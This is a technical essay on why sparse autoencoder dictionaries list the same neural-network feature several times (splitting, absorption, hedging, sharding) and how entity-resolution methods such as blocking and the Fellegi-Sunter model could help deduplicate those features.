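# Deduplicating and Canonicalizing Features Found by Sparse Dictionary Methods

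## What is a learned feature inventory, and what would it mean to canonicalize one?

A learned feature inventory is a list of the properties that a neural network appears to represent internally, such as "this text is in French" or "this word belongs to a legal document". To build one, researchers train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on recordings of the first network's internal activity, then attach a short description to each unit the second network learns. A single SAE can yield more than a hundred thousand units, many of which stand for the same property or for overlapping parts of it. Canonicalizing the inventory means grouping the entries that stand for the same property and giving each group one identifier.

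Two older fields have worked on similar problems. Database researchers decide which entries in a customer file belong to the same person, and language processing researchers decide which phrases taken from text express the same relation. How much their methods help with feature inventories depends on what the entries are and how they arise.

### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long vector of numbers and rewrites that vector layer by layer. The vector for one token at one place in the network is called an activation vector. In some layers, each number in it is the output of one neuron. Trying to understand the network one neuron at a time mostly fails, because many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and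 colleagues (2023) found one in a 512-neuron layer of a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another. With more features than that, some directions overlap, and reading one feature picks up a little of the others. A network can tolerate this interference if each feature is rarely active, because interference is then rare too, and a nonlinear readout can suppress most of it (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*).

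Neurons can also respond to several things for reasons other than superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that features at right angles to each other still look mixed in individual neurons when their directions do not line up with the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for A or B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though the example involves no superposition.

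### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features correspond to directions in activation space, an SAE can find them by writing an activation vector x of n numbers as a sum of a few directions from a learned set of m, where m is usually much larger than n. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) studies an SAE with 131,072 learned directions for activation vectors of 4,096 numbers.

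The first half of an SAE, the encoder, computes how strongly each unit fires:

f = σ(Wx + b)

Here W is a matrix of learned weights with m rows and n columns, and b is a vector of m learned offsets, or biases. The function σ replaces negative values with zero (and in some designs small positive values too). The result f is a list of m activations, f₁ to fₘ, nearly all of them zero. The second half, the decoder, builds an approximation of x from those activations:

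x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

Each dᵢ is a vector of n numbers, the decoder direction of unit i, and c is one more learned bias. Training adjusts W, b, c and all the directions to make the following loss small on average over a very large number of activation vectors (Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion):

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second penalizes activity and is weighted by the constant λ. A higher λ gives fewer active units and a worse reconstruction. Decoder directions are normally fixed at length 1. Otherwise, the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming any sparser, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest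 activations for each input.

A toy case with three dimensions and four units shows the arithmetic. Let x = (2.1, 1.8, 2.4) and c = 0, and let each unit's row of W equal its decoder direction.

| Unit | Fires on | Decoder direction | Wx | Bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | French text | (1, 0, 0) | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | legal language | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | dates | (0, 1, 0) | 1.8 | −2.5 | 0 |
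| 4 | place names | (0, 0, 1) | 2.4 | −2.5 | 0 |

Two units are active. The reconstruction is 2.0 × (1, 0, 0) + 3.0 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.0, 1.8, 2.4), which differs from x by 0.1 in one coordinate, giving a squared error of 0.01. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 and the loss is 0.51. Units 1, 3 and 4 could produce the same reconstruction with activations of 2.0, 1.8 and 2.4, but the penalty would be 0.62 and the loss 0.63. Because training minimizes the loss, it favors the two-unit solution, which represents the token as coming from a French legal text.

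Transcoders and crosscoders are closely related to SAEs. A transcoder predicts a network component's output from its input, so its units describe a step of computation and not just a state. A crosscoder uses one shared set of units to reconstruct the activations of several layers or several models, and each unit has a separate decoder direction for each layer or model.

### Latents, features and labels

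The literature often uses "feature" both for a unit of the SAE and for whatever that unit has picked up. Discussing duplicates requires a separate word for each, because the question is how many units capture the same thing. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) distinguishes latents from features. A latent is a learned unit, consisting of an activation function (how strongly it fires on each input) and a decoder direction (what it adds to the reconstruction when it fires). A feature is a property of the model's representations or behaviour that one or more latents may capture. The full set of latents in one SAE is its dictionary. An inventory is the list researchers keep after labelling, filtering or merging a dictionary.

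Language models generate the labels because a hundred thousand latents are too many for people to read through. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* is a typical example of this approach.

In that 2025 study, GPT-4.1 wrote a one-line explanation of each latent based on the 40 text excerpts that activated it most strongly. To score each explanation, a model was given it along with 100 new examples, half of which activated the latent, and had to pick out the ones that did. The model judged whole sentences in one version (detection) and only highlighted words in another (fuzzing). Labelling and scoring 540 latents cost about $50, of which $45 went to scoring.

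The procedure has known weaknesses. The strongest examples may misrepresent what a latent does at ordinary strength, so *DECODE* (2026), a study of failures in automatic interpretation, draws five examples from each of four bands of activation strength. A bad label can also score well. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in 10,000. A random test set will probably contain neither, and then a judge that always answers "does not fire" gives the label "Socrates" a perfect score. The paper proposes asking the judge to rank three examples by activation strength instead. For all 80 synthetic features in one test, this method scored the correct explanation above one that swapped high and medium activations. Yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22.

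A worse problem with comparing labels to find duplicates is that labels vary with the labeller. *SAGE* (2025), which proposes an automated explainer that tests its own hypotheses, reports that different language models often give divergent explanations of the same latent. Two copies of one latent can therefore get different descriptions, and two latents that do different things may both be labelled "legal language".

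### Records, relations and the shared task

Suppose a shop's customer file contains these three records:

- Katherine Doyle, 14 Mill Road, born 3 May 1984
- Kate Doyle, 14 Mill Rd, no birth date
- K. Doyle-Marsh, 9 Quay Street, born 3 May 1984

All three records refer to one woman, who married and moved. In database terms she is the entity, and entity resolution means deciding which records refer to the same entity. The first two records share an address, and the first and third share a birth date. The second and third have little in common beyond part of a surname, so the evidence for joining them comes from what each shares with the first.

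The second problem comes from open information extraction, in which a program collects statements from text as triples of subject, relation phrase and object, without a fixed list of relations. From three articles about the same chemist, it might extract "was born in", "birthplace is" and "is a native of", each followed by the name of the same city. All three give the chemist's birthplace, so canonicalization groups the phrases under a single identifier, perhaps with "was born in" as the representative. The phrases are not perfect synonyms, because "was born in" can also be followed by a year, and botanists use "is a native of" for plants.

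In each case there are more items than underlying things, and no one has a list of those things to check against. Latents correspond to the records or phrases, and features to the people or relations. A canonicalized inventory would have one entry per feature, with an identifier, a label and a list of its latents.

Zhang and Wang similarly describe the ideal dictionary as having one unit per concept and one concept per unit. They expect departures from this ideal because researchers fix the number of latents before training, without knowing how many concepts the layer represents. With too few latents, some concepts go missing or have to share one. With too many, the extra latents either never fire or repeat concepts that already have one.

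"Canonical" also has a stronger meaning in this literature. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a canonical set of units as unique, complete and impossible to break down further, and argues that SAEs do not find such a set. Duplicate features can be grouped without meeting these conditions.

### What duplicates cost

The most obvious problem with duplicate latents is that they make the feature count wrong. Forty latents with medical labels may represent forty medical features or only a dozen. Zhang and Wang looked for near-duplicates in more than 600 SAEs, counting two latents as redundant when the cosine between their decoder directions was at least 0.7 (it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles). They then ranked latents by their share of total activation. In the median SAE, latents in the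 top quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. A cosine of 0.7 does not prove that two latents capture the same feature, but the pattern is a concern because analysts will encounter these high-activation latents most often.

Duplicate latents can distort attribution, the attempt to say which features contributed to an output. Suppose we add a fifth latent to the toy example, with the same direction as the legal-language latent, and the two split its contribution equally, at 1.5 each. The reconstruction and loss don't change, but an analyst who ranks latents by contribution will now put French text first, at 2.0, even though legal language still contributes 3.0 in total.

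Duplicate latents can also write almost the same direction but fire in different contexts. Zhang and Wang describe how an attribution then identifies the context-specific latent and hides the shared concept. In one SAE, they found a latent for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose". In their sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. When the researchers added each direction separately at positions where neither latent was active, the score of the same target word rose by similar amounts, 0.56 and 0.61 on average. This result covers only one pair and one target word, so it shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

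Steering means changing a model's behaviour by changing its activations, and the effect of duplicate latents on it depends on whether one adds or removes a direction. In the toy example, switching off one of the two legal-language latents leaves half the signal in place. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Many Are My Names*, a study of how a model represents its assistant persona. In a preliminary check, removing a single latent rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to. They attribute this to redundant latents and to the model's ability to recover the same information from other tokens. They argue that adding a direction avoids the problem, which must be true for latents with identical directions, because pushing along one pushes along all of them. However, they used large pushes, at twice the latent's peak activation. Weak steering does not in itself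 indicate duplicates. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) attributes it to curved geometry, in which each latent covers a small patch of a curved surface and a straight push leaves the surface.

The most important problem for safety work is probably the incomplete audit. An auditor who wants to know when a model represents a concept may find one latent that fits and stop there. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a latent for "starts with S" fires on seven of ten suitable words but misses "short", "small" and "sound", which other latents cover. A monitor built on the first latent would miss those three words, and that latent's top examples would not reveal the gap. Danilov and colleagues allowed for such gaps when choosing which latents to study. They assumed that a feature is spread over about 2.5 latents, so they accepted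 any latent that fired on 40% of samples at the relevant token. They took the rough figure of 2.5 from other SAEs because they had no measurement for their own.

Parts of speech are known categories, so they can be used to test whether a dictionary has one latent per category. Bondielli and colleagues counted how many latents it takes for at least one to fire on 95% of the words in each of the 17 standard parts of speech. They did not find one latent per category. The combined set had 498 latents, 12% of which served more than one category. A classifier that used only these 498 did about as well as one that used the whole dictionary, and replacing half of them with random latents lowered accuracy from 0.89 to 0.69. An auditor who chose a single "noun" latent would therefore have missed much of what the dictionary represents about nouns. But the latents are not all duplicates. Some respond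 to particular word forms, and a small category such as determiners may be represented only by a few of these form-specific latents. Whether "noun" should be one entry in the inventory or many depends on what the auditor wants to find.

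## How do sparse dictionaries come to list one concept several times?

The training loss of an SAE adds up reconstruction error and total activation, with no term for repetition. Several arrangements of latents that repeat a concept have a loss as low as an arrangement with one latent per concept, or lower. Merging the latents is the right repair for only some of these arrangements, and the others need different ones.

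### Near-identical duplicates

As with the two legal-language latents in the toy example, the loss is the same however two identical latents divide an activation between them, so training has no incentive to remove either one. Zhang and Wang argue that sparsity discourages pairs with matching encoders, because one latent with direction d₁ + d₂ could replace both at a lower penalty. When decoder directions have length 1, however, the reduction depends on the angle between them. Two latents that each fire at 1 incur a penalty of 2. If the cosine of their directions is 0.7, the sum of the directions has length √3.4, so a single latent could replace them with a penalty of about 1.84. If the directions are identical, the sum has length 2 and the penalty does not fall. A Top-K SAE, which keeps only the k largest activations, differs because an exact copy takes up one of the k places whenever both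 latents fire.

Merging is the right repair here. Adding the two activations and keeping the one direction loses nothing.

### Splitting and composition

In splitting, several narrower latents in a large dictionary replace one latent of a smaller dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. One SAE with about 16,000 latents had one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". To find splits, they trained a classifier for each letter on the single most useful latent, then on two, and so on. They counted a split when an extra latent raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03, and they found more splits in sparser SAEs.

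A small calculation shows why. Let p be the direction for "starts with L", and let u and v be the directions for capital and lowercase, all of length 1 and at right angles. A capital-L token then has the activation vector p + u. With λ = 0.1, three possible dictionaries compare as follows on that token:

| Latents in the dictionary | Latents active | Squared error | Penalty before λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
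| "starts with L" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| "starts with L", "capital", "lowercase" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 |
| "capital L", "lowercase l" | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.14 |

A single latent pointing along p + u has to fire at that vector's full length, which is √2, or about 1.41. The split dictionary has the lowest loss, even though it no longer has a latent for the letter itself.

The same arithmetic can lead a dictionary to combine several concepts in one latent. Suppose a model represents objects that each have one of three colours and one of three shapes. With six latents, one per colour and one per shape, every object needs two active latents and incurs a penalty of 2. If the dictionary instead has nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", each object needs only one, and the penalty falls to 1.41. A dictionary with room for only six latents has to represent colours and shapes separately,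 but one with room for nine gets a lower loss by combining them. The larger dictionary then lists blue three times and square three times, even though no two of its latents are duplicates.

Merging is optional when one concept has split into several latents, but it is wrong when each latent is a composition of several concepts. Chanin and colleagues do not regard the two "L" latents as a problem, since some purposes call for one entry and others for two. An inventory can serve both by placing the pair under a common parent. "Blue square" has no such parent, because it belongs with "blue circle" by colour and with "red square" by shape. Joining every pair that shares a property would eventually put all nine latents in one group. The solution is to record each latent as its parts, such as blue plus square. Researchers have tried this by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the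 first. Chanin and colleagues report that this broke an "Einstein" latent into parts such as "German" and "physicist".

Some concepts may need several latents however well training goes. In an SAE that only replaces negative values with zero, each latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that one latent can separate a concept, defined as a set of inputs, from everything else only if such a boundary can. If a concept's examples lie on both sides of unrelated text, no single latent can separate them from that text, and a few latents that each cover one part may be the best available. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also warn that adding latents does not always produce clean splits, especially when a specific concept must be separated from the rest of a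 general one.

### Absorption and hedging

Absorption also involves a general and a specific concept, but the general latent fails to fire on some examples of its concept. In the case that Chanin and colleagues examined most closely, a Gemma Scope latent fired on most tokens starting with "s" but not on "short". A second latent, which fired on variants of "short", supplied the information that the token starts with "s".

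This outcome again has a lower loss. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", again of length 1 and at right angles. The token "short" has the vector f₁ + f₂. In the straightforward solution, both latents fire at 1, and the penalty is 2. In the absorbed solution, the general latent's encoder direction is f₁ − f₂. This gives 1 on other S words, but on "short" it gives (f₁ − f₂)·(f₁ + f₂) = 0, so the general latent does not fire. The "short" latent alone writes f₁ + f₂, so the reconstruction is still perfect.

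Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as a dictionary moves from the first solution to the second. With a degree of absorption δ between 0 and 1, the average penalty is

P(both) × (2 − δ) + P(general only)

If the general feature occurs on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, always together with the general one, the average penalty falls from 0.30 at δ = 0 to 0.25 at δ = 1. The proof allows the absorbing latent's decoder direction to be longer than 1. If the length is fixed at 1, that latent must fire at 1.41, and the average penalty is 0.27, still below 0.30.

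Small SAEs trained on artificial data learned this solution. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on data built from four features at right angles in 50 dimensions, using the frequencies just given. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one rare feature occurred only alongside the common one, its latent absorbed the common feature's direction. Some of this effect remained when 5% of the rare feature's occurrences came without the common one. The general latent then fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs containing both features.

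In the Gemma SAE, the "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a trained classifier used for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the general latent, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", and this effect disappeared once the researchers removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the classifier's.

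They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including their own SAEs for Qwen2 and Llama 3.2, and the rate rose with width and sparsity. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it requires the general latent to be completely inactive and one other latent to dominate. It also covers only first letters, which are unusually easy to check.

Merging the two latents would close the gap in the "starts with S" latent but would delete the entry for "short", which also carries other information about that word. It would be better to keep both entries and add a note to the general one that the property also holds whenever the "short" latent fires.

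Very narrow dictionaries have a related problem called hedging, which comes from the reconstruction error and not from the sparsity penalty. With the same two features but only one latent and no biases, a latent that points exactly along f₁ misses f₂ on 5% of inputs, and the average squared error is 0.05. Tilting the latent about 13 degrees towards f₂ makes the reconstruction slightly worse when f₁ occurs alone but much better when both occur, and the average error falls to 0.038. In a larger but still too narrow dictionary, a concept without its own latent can similarly tilt the latent of every concept it often accompanies. Merging those latents would join concepts that merely occur together. The missing concept needs its own latent, which usually means a wider dictionary.

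### Sharding

Zhang and Wang use the term "sharding" for two latents that have different encoders but write nearly the same direction in different contexts. Their latents for "the" and "whose" are an example. In another SAE, two latents had a decoder cosine similarity of 0.76 but never fired together in a fresh sample of text. One fired on "they" and the other on "he" and "she".

If two latents share a concept and exactly one of them fires wherever it occurs, the reconstruction and the sparsity penalty are the same as for a single latent. The loss is therefore the same too, as it is for exact duplicates. Zhang and Wang suggest that some training methods may favor the split, because many include a term that penalizes dead latents (those that almost never fire), and dividing a concept between two latents keeps both in use.

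Sharding overlaps with splitting, and the two differ mainly in how researchers detect them. They detect splitting by comparing dictionaries of different sizes, and sharding by comparing directions and firing patterns within one dictionary. If "they" and "he or she" had shared a latent in a smaller dictionary, the pair would be an example of both. Whether to merge the pair depends on what the dictionary is used for. Someone who wants to know what the latents add to the model's activations can treat them as one entry, provided the entry lists the contexts in which each latent fires, but someone studying how the model distinguishes singular from plural should keep them separate.

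### How common repetition is

Zhang and Wang's survey of more than 600 SAEs is the broadest measurement. It is part of a framework in which a good dictionary's latents form an "atomic interpretable unit" basis, meaning units that can be given credit in an explanation without being broken down further. The framework requires one latent per concept and one concept per latent, with no missing concepts, no unused latents and few latents firing on any one input.

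They measured redundancy by decoder directions alone, because these determine what a latent contributes. To check this measure, they compared 95,206 pairs of latents from 136 SAEs and found that pairs with more similar directions tended to have more similar written explanations. The rank correlation was 0.42, so similarity in direction is only a rough guide to similarity in meaning.

At a cosine threshold of 0.7, most latents had no redundant partner. Across seven SAE designs, 0.2% to 3.8% of latents in the top quarter by share of activation had at least one, and no more than 2.8% did in any other quarter. But among the ten latents with the largest share of activation, 34% to 93% had a redundant partner, depending on the design. The worst case was a 65,536-latent SAE trained on a tiny one-layer model of children's stories. It had 1.3 million redundant pairs, 99% of them within the top quarter.

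The concentration among high-activation latents appeared at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9, and at 0.7 the top quarter had more than its share of redundant partners in 71.5% of SAEs. The result depends partly on the treatment of dead latents, whose directions often stay close to their random starting values and can match by accident. In a separate analysis of pairs within the same quarter, the top quarter held the most redundant pairs in 72–83% of SAEs, depending on the threshold, but in only 45–67% when the count included dead latents. The higher figures exclude dead latents only from the bottom quarter, which biases the comparison towards the top quarter. The 71.5% figure is more reliable because it applies the same rule to all four quarters, but it comes from a sample of about 12,000 tokens, in which many rare latents never fire and so are not counted.

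Pairs of latents with similar directions are often not duplicates. Zhang and Wang sorted such pairs by where the two latents fired, and compared some of them with pairs that fired about equally often but had a cosine similarity below 0.3.

| Firing pattern | Cosine of 0.7 or more | Cosine below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Each fires on at least 80% of the other's positions | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| One fires almost entirely within the other's positions | 15.3% | 1.2% |
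| Largely separate positions | 21.5% | 80.0% |
| Partial overlap | 33.3% | 16.7% |

Only the pairs in the top row, less than a third of the total, look like duplicates by both direction and firing. Pairs in the second row may involve absorption, but establishing that also requires evidence that the general latent fails to fire where it should. Largely separate firing is not enough to establish sharding, because it is normal for unrelated latents. A language model judged examples from both groups of separately firing pairs without knowing which group they came from. It consistently described 13.3% of the similar-direction pairs as subtypes of one category, compared with 3.3% of the controls. For more than half of the pairs in each group, it could not make an assessment.

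*Beyond Sparsity*, a poster by Pan, Wang and Lei, reports that 85% of features in standard Top-K SAEs are unique, but it does not define "unique" or state a threshold for deduplication. Its experiments use two small models, and its chart of the share of latents left after deduplication has a scale from 60% to 85%, so 85% may be nearer the best case than the typical one. Without a definition, the 85% figure shows only that Pan, Wang and Lei found a noticeable minority of repeats.

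Even well-defined figures vary with the threshold. Suppose two latents share a component of length s, and each also has its own component of length t at right angles to everything else. The cosine between their directions is

s² / (s² + t²)

The "capital L" and "lowercase l" latents in the worked example have s = t, so their cosine is 0.5 and a threshold of 0.7 misses them. A pair reaches 0.7 only if its shared component is at least 1.5 times as long as the separate one. At 0.9, the threshold used in *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), a study of SAEs built from several smaller "expert" networks, the shared component must be three times as long. Full absorption between equally strong features gives a cosine of 0.707, which counts as redundant at 0.7 but not at 0.75. In real SAEs the cosine can be much lower, as the weak alignment of the "short" latent suggests.

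Prevalence figures also differ in what they count. Fifty copies of one latent form 1,225 redundant pairs, but deduplication would remove only 49 latents. *Beyond Redundancy* reports the share of latents with at least one close neighbour, which would include all 50. A prevalence figure is therefore hard to interpret without both its threshold and its unit of counting. Any count based on decoder cosine alone will also miss most splits and compositions.

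### Whether trained dictionaries reach the optimum

The arithmetic for splitting, composition and absorption compares the loss of different solutions. It explains what a trained dictionary contains only if training finds the solution with the lower loss, and a synthetic experiment in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) gives reason to doubt that it does. The experiment followed a protocol from a published research agenda on superposition. That agenda includes a proof that, when one feature never occurs without another, the best dictionary has one direction for the more general feature and one for the combination of both, which is the absorbed solution described above.

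The experiment used 256 known features in 64 dimensions. When no feature depended on another, about eight were active at once. Plascencia trained 20 SAEs from different random starts in each of ten settings, for a total of 200. The settings varied the sparsity penalty, the number of latents and the share of features arranged in dependent pairs. An SAE achieved full recovery if every feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to it. A latent counted as a "merge" if it was close to a combination of two features, as an absorbing latent would be.

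None of the 200 SAEs recovered the full set of features, and none contained a merge. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet only 0.42% of features had a matching latent of their own. For the typical feature, the highest cosine similarity with any latent averaged between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting. The SAEs activated 10 to 28 times as many latents as the true description uses, although this count includes activations barely above zero. Only the setting with 512 latents produced several latents for one feature, in 5 of 20 runs.

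Longer training did not help. Doubling the number of updates in the setting with the best alignment raised the typical best cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia then trained another 3,300 SAEs across all 165 settings in the protocol, using a faster and more common training procedure, and again found no recovery and no merges. A third of these SAEs had only 128 latents and could not have recovered 256 features, but the rest could have.

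These results undermine the inference from "this arrangement has a lower loss in a small example" to "trained dictionaries contain this arrangement". Small examples can show which arrangement the loss favors, but only measurements on a particular dictionary can show how far training produced it. The results do not show that training missed the optimum of its own loss. As Plascencia points out, the proof covers two features and assumes the best possible activations for every input, whereas an SAE has to compute its activations with a simple encoder, and this one had 256 features to represent. The best solution under those conditions may be diffuse. The results also do not contradict the absorption that Chanin and colleagues observed, since that study used fewer artificial features, set at right angles, and also found absorption in SAEs trained on real language models.

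The diffuse outcome would also be a problem for canonicalizing an inventory, because grouping latents assumes that most of them line up with some feature, even if several line up with the same one. In Plascencia's SAEs, most latents did not line up with any feature, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect.

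## How does entity resolution decide that two records describe one thing?

Grouping latents requires a rule for deciding which ones belong together. Automatic rules for matching records date from 1959, when Howard Newcombe and colleagues used a computer to link birth records to marriage records in British Columbia. A pipeline today usually has five steps: it picks out the pairs of records worth comparing, compares their fields, decides whether each pair matches, uses those decisions to group the records, and chooses or builds one record to represent each group. As Steorts (2023) points out in *A Primer on the Data Cleaning Pipeline*, an error at one step carries over into the next.

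### Blocking

A file of n records contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is too many to compare when the file is large. Newcombe and colleagues had 34,138 birth records and 114,471 marriage records, or 3.9 billion possible pairs, and their computer could link ten records a minute. A dictionary of 131,072 latents has 8.6 billion pairs. Blocking sorts the records into blocks and compares only records in the same block.

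The simplest method puts records in the same block if they agree on a chosen field, such as postcode. Newcombe and colleagues used Soundex, a code that keeps the first letter of a name and turns the rest into three digits, so names that sound alike often get the same code. "Ayad" on a marriage record and "Ayot" on a birth record both become A300. Their full procedure found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were wrong, according to Binette and Steorts's (2022) review, *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*.

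Blocking on a single field can miss matches when that field is wrong or out of date. In the shop's customer file, blocking on address groups Katherine and Kate Doyle of 14 Mill Road, but Katherine is never compared with K. Doyle-Marsh of 9 Quay Street. Blocking on birth date puts those two records in the same block. Practitioners therefore often run several passes, each blocking on a different field, and compare every pair that shares a block in at least one pass.

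Other methods use all the fields at once. The software package BlockingPy (Strojny and Beręsewicz, 2025) joins each record's fields into one string, converts the string into a vector, and searches for the vectors closest to it. The search is approximate, which makes it fast. In a test on two files of fictitious people with about 25,000 records each, it cut 624 million possible pairs to about 25,000 and kept 997 of 1,000 known matches. This kind of blocking would be easy to apply to latents, because their decoder directions are already vectors.

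The two figures in that test correspond to standard measures. Papadakis, Skoutas and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Blocking and Filtering Techniques for Entity Resolution*, define pair completeness as the share of true matches that blocking keeps, and the reduction ratio as the share of comparisons that it avoids. Raising one usually lowers the other. Pair completeness matters more for accuracy, because later steps rarely recover a pair that blocking has dropped. Lauren, White and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic linkage with graphs*, give the example of Salomea Skłodowska and Marie Curie, two names that belong to one person but have nothing in common. Only a third record that resembles both could link them.

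### Comparing fields

For each remaining pair, software compares the records field by field and stores the results in a list called a comparison vector. Some fields are recorded only as matching or not, while names get a string similarity score that allows for spelling errors. McVeigh, Spahn and Murray (2020), in *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking*, linked scanned Californian voter lists from the 1930s, in which one merchant appears as both "Herbert A. Dams" and "Herbert A. Adams". The two surnames score 0.85 out of 1, and every other field agrees exactly. They then group similarity scores into a few levels, such as "same", "similar" and "different", because estimating how often each level occurs is easier than modeling a continuous score.

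Many working systems apply fixed rules to the comparison vector, for example linking two records if they agree on all fields but one. Such rules are fast and easy to explain, but they treat agreement on a rare surname the same as agreement on a common one. They also give no measure of how certain a link is.

### The Fellegi-Sunter model

In 1969, Fellegi and Sunter published the model that most probabilistic systems still use, in *Theory for Record Linkage*. It needs two probabilities for each field:

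- m is the probability that the field agrees if the two records refer to the same entity.
- u is the probability that it agrees if they refer to different entities.

*The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide from the free linkage program Splink, describes m as largely a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. Agreement on a field adds log₂(m/u) bits to the evidence for a match, and disagreement adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)) bits, which is normally negative. A missing value adds 0. Each additional bit doubles the odds of a match. For a surname with m = 0.95 and u = 0.01, agreement adds log₂(95), or +6.6 bits, and disagreement adds log₂(0.05/0.99), or −4.3 bits.

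The shop might use these illustrative values:

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.90 | 0.01 | +6.5 | −3.3 |
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.6 | −4.3 |
| Address | 0.80 | 0.001 | +9.6 | −2.3 |
| Birth date | 0.98 | 0.0001 | +13.3 | −5.6 |

People move house, so a different address is only weak evidence against a match. Two different people rarely have the same birth date, so a shared one is strong evidence for a match. Surnames can also agree partially, as with "Doyle" and "Doyle-Marsh", so partial agreement needs its own weight. If 2% of matching pairs and 0.1% of non-matching pairs share only part of a surname, that weight is log₂(0.02/0.001), or +4.3.

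The weights then have to overcome the low odds that any two records match in the first place. If one pair in 1,000 matches, the starting point is log₂(1/999), or about −10. Suppose the software knows that Kate is short for Katherine and treats the initial "K." as a missing first name. The three Doyle records, numbered in the order in which they first appeared, then give these totals:

| Records | First name | Surname | Address | Birth date | Start | Total | Match probability |
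|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +6.5 | +6.6 | +9.6 | 0 | −10.0 | +12.7 | 0.9999 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | +4.3 | −2.3 | +13.3 | −10.0 | +5.3 | 0.975 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | +4.3 | −2.3 | 0 | −10.0 | −8.0 | 0.004 |

Fellegi and Sunter's rule allows three decisions: link, non-link, and "possible link", which sends the pair to a person for review. The user chooses two error rates, the share of non-matching pairs that the rule may link and the share of matching pairs that it may reject. Suppose the shop accepts 0.1% for the first and 1% for the second, and compares only surname and address. There are four possible outcomes:

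| Outcome | Probability if matching | Probability if not | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree | 0.76 | 0.00001 | 76,000 | Link |
| Only address agrees | 0.04 | 0.00099 | 40 | Link |
| Only surname agrees | 0.19 | 0.00999 | 19 | Possible link |
| Neither agrees | 0.01 | 0.98901 | 0.01 | Non-link |

The rule ranks the outcomes by ratio. It links pairs from the highest ratio down until the probabilities in the third column add up to 0.001, and rejects pairs from the lowest ratio up until those in the second column add up to 0.01. These two stopping points are the upper and lower thresholds, and pairs between them go to review. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same error rates sends fewer pairs to review.

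Low error rates can still produce many errors. A file of 1,000 records has 499,500 pairs. If 500 of them match, the rule in the table links 400 matching pairs and 499 non-matching ones, so more than half of its links are wrong. Reviewers receive another 95 matching pairs and almost 5,000 non-matching ones. The shop therefore needs more fields or a much stricter first error rate.

### Estimating m and u without labels

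The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm can estimate these probabilities without labeled pairs. It treats the observed comparison vectors as a mixture of two groups, matches and non-matches, and starts from rough guesses for m, u and the share of pairs that match. It first uses these guesses to calculate a match probability for each pair. It then re-estimates m for each field as the proportion of matches that agree on it, counting a pair with a match probability of 0.9 as nine-tenths of a match and one-tenth of a non-match. It re-estimates u and the share of matches in the same way, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. The resulting groups are the two that best fit the data, but they may not be matches and non-matches. In a file full of families, one group could be pairs from the same household.

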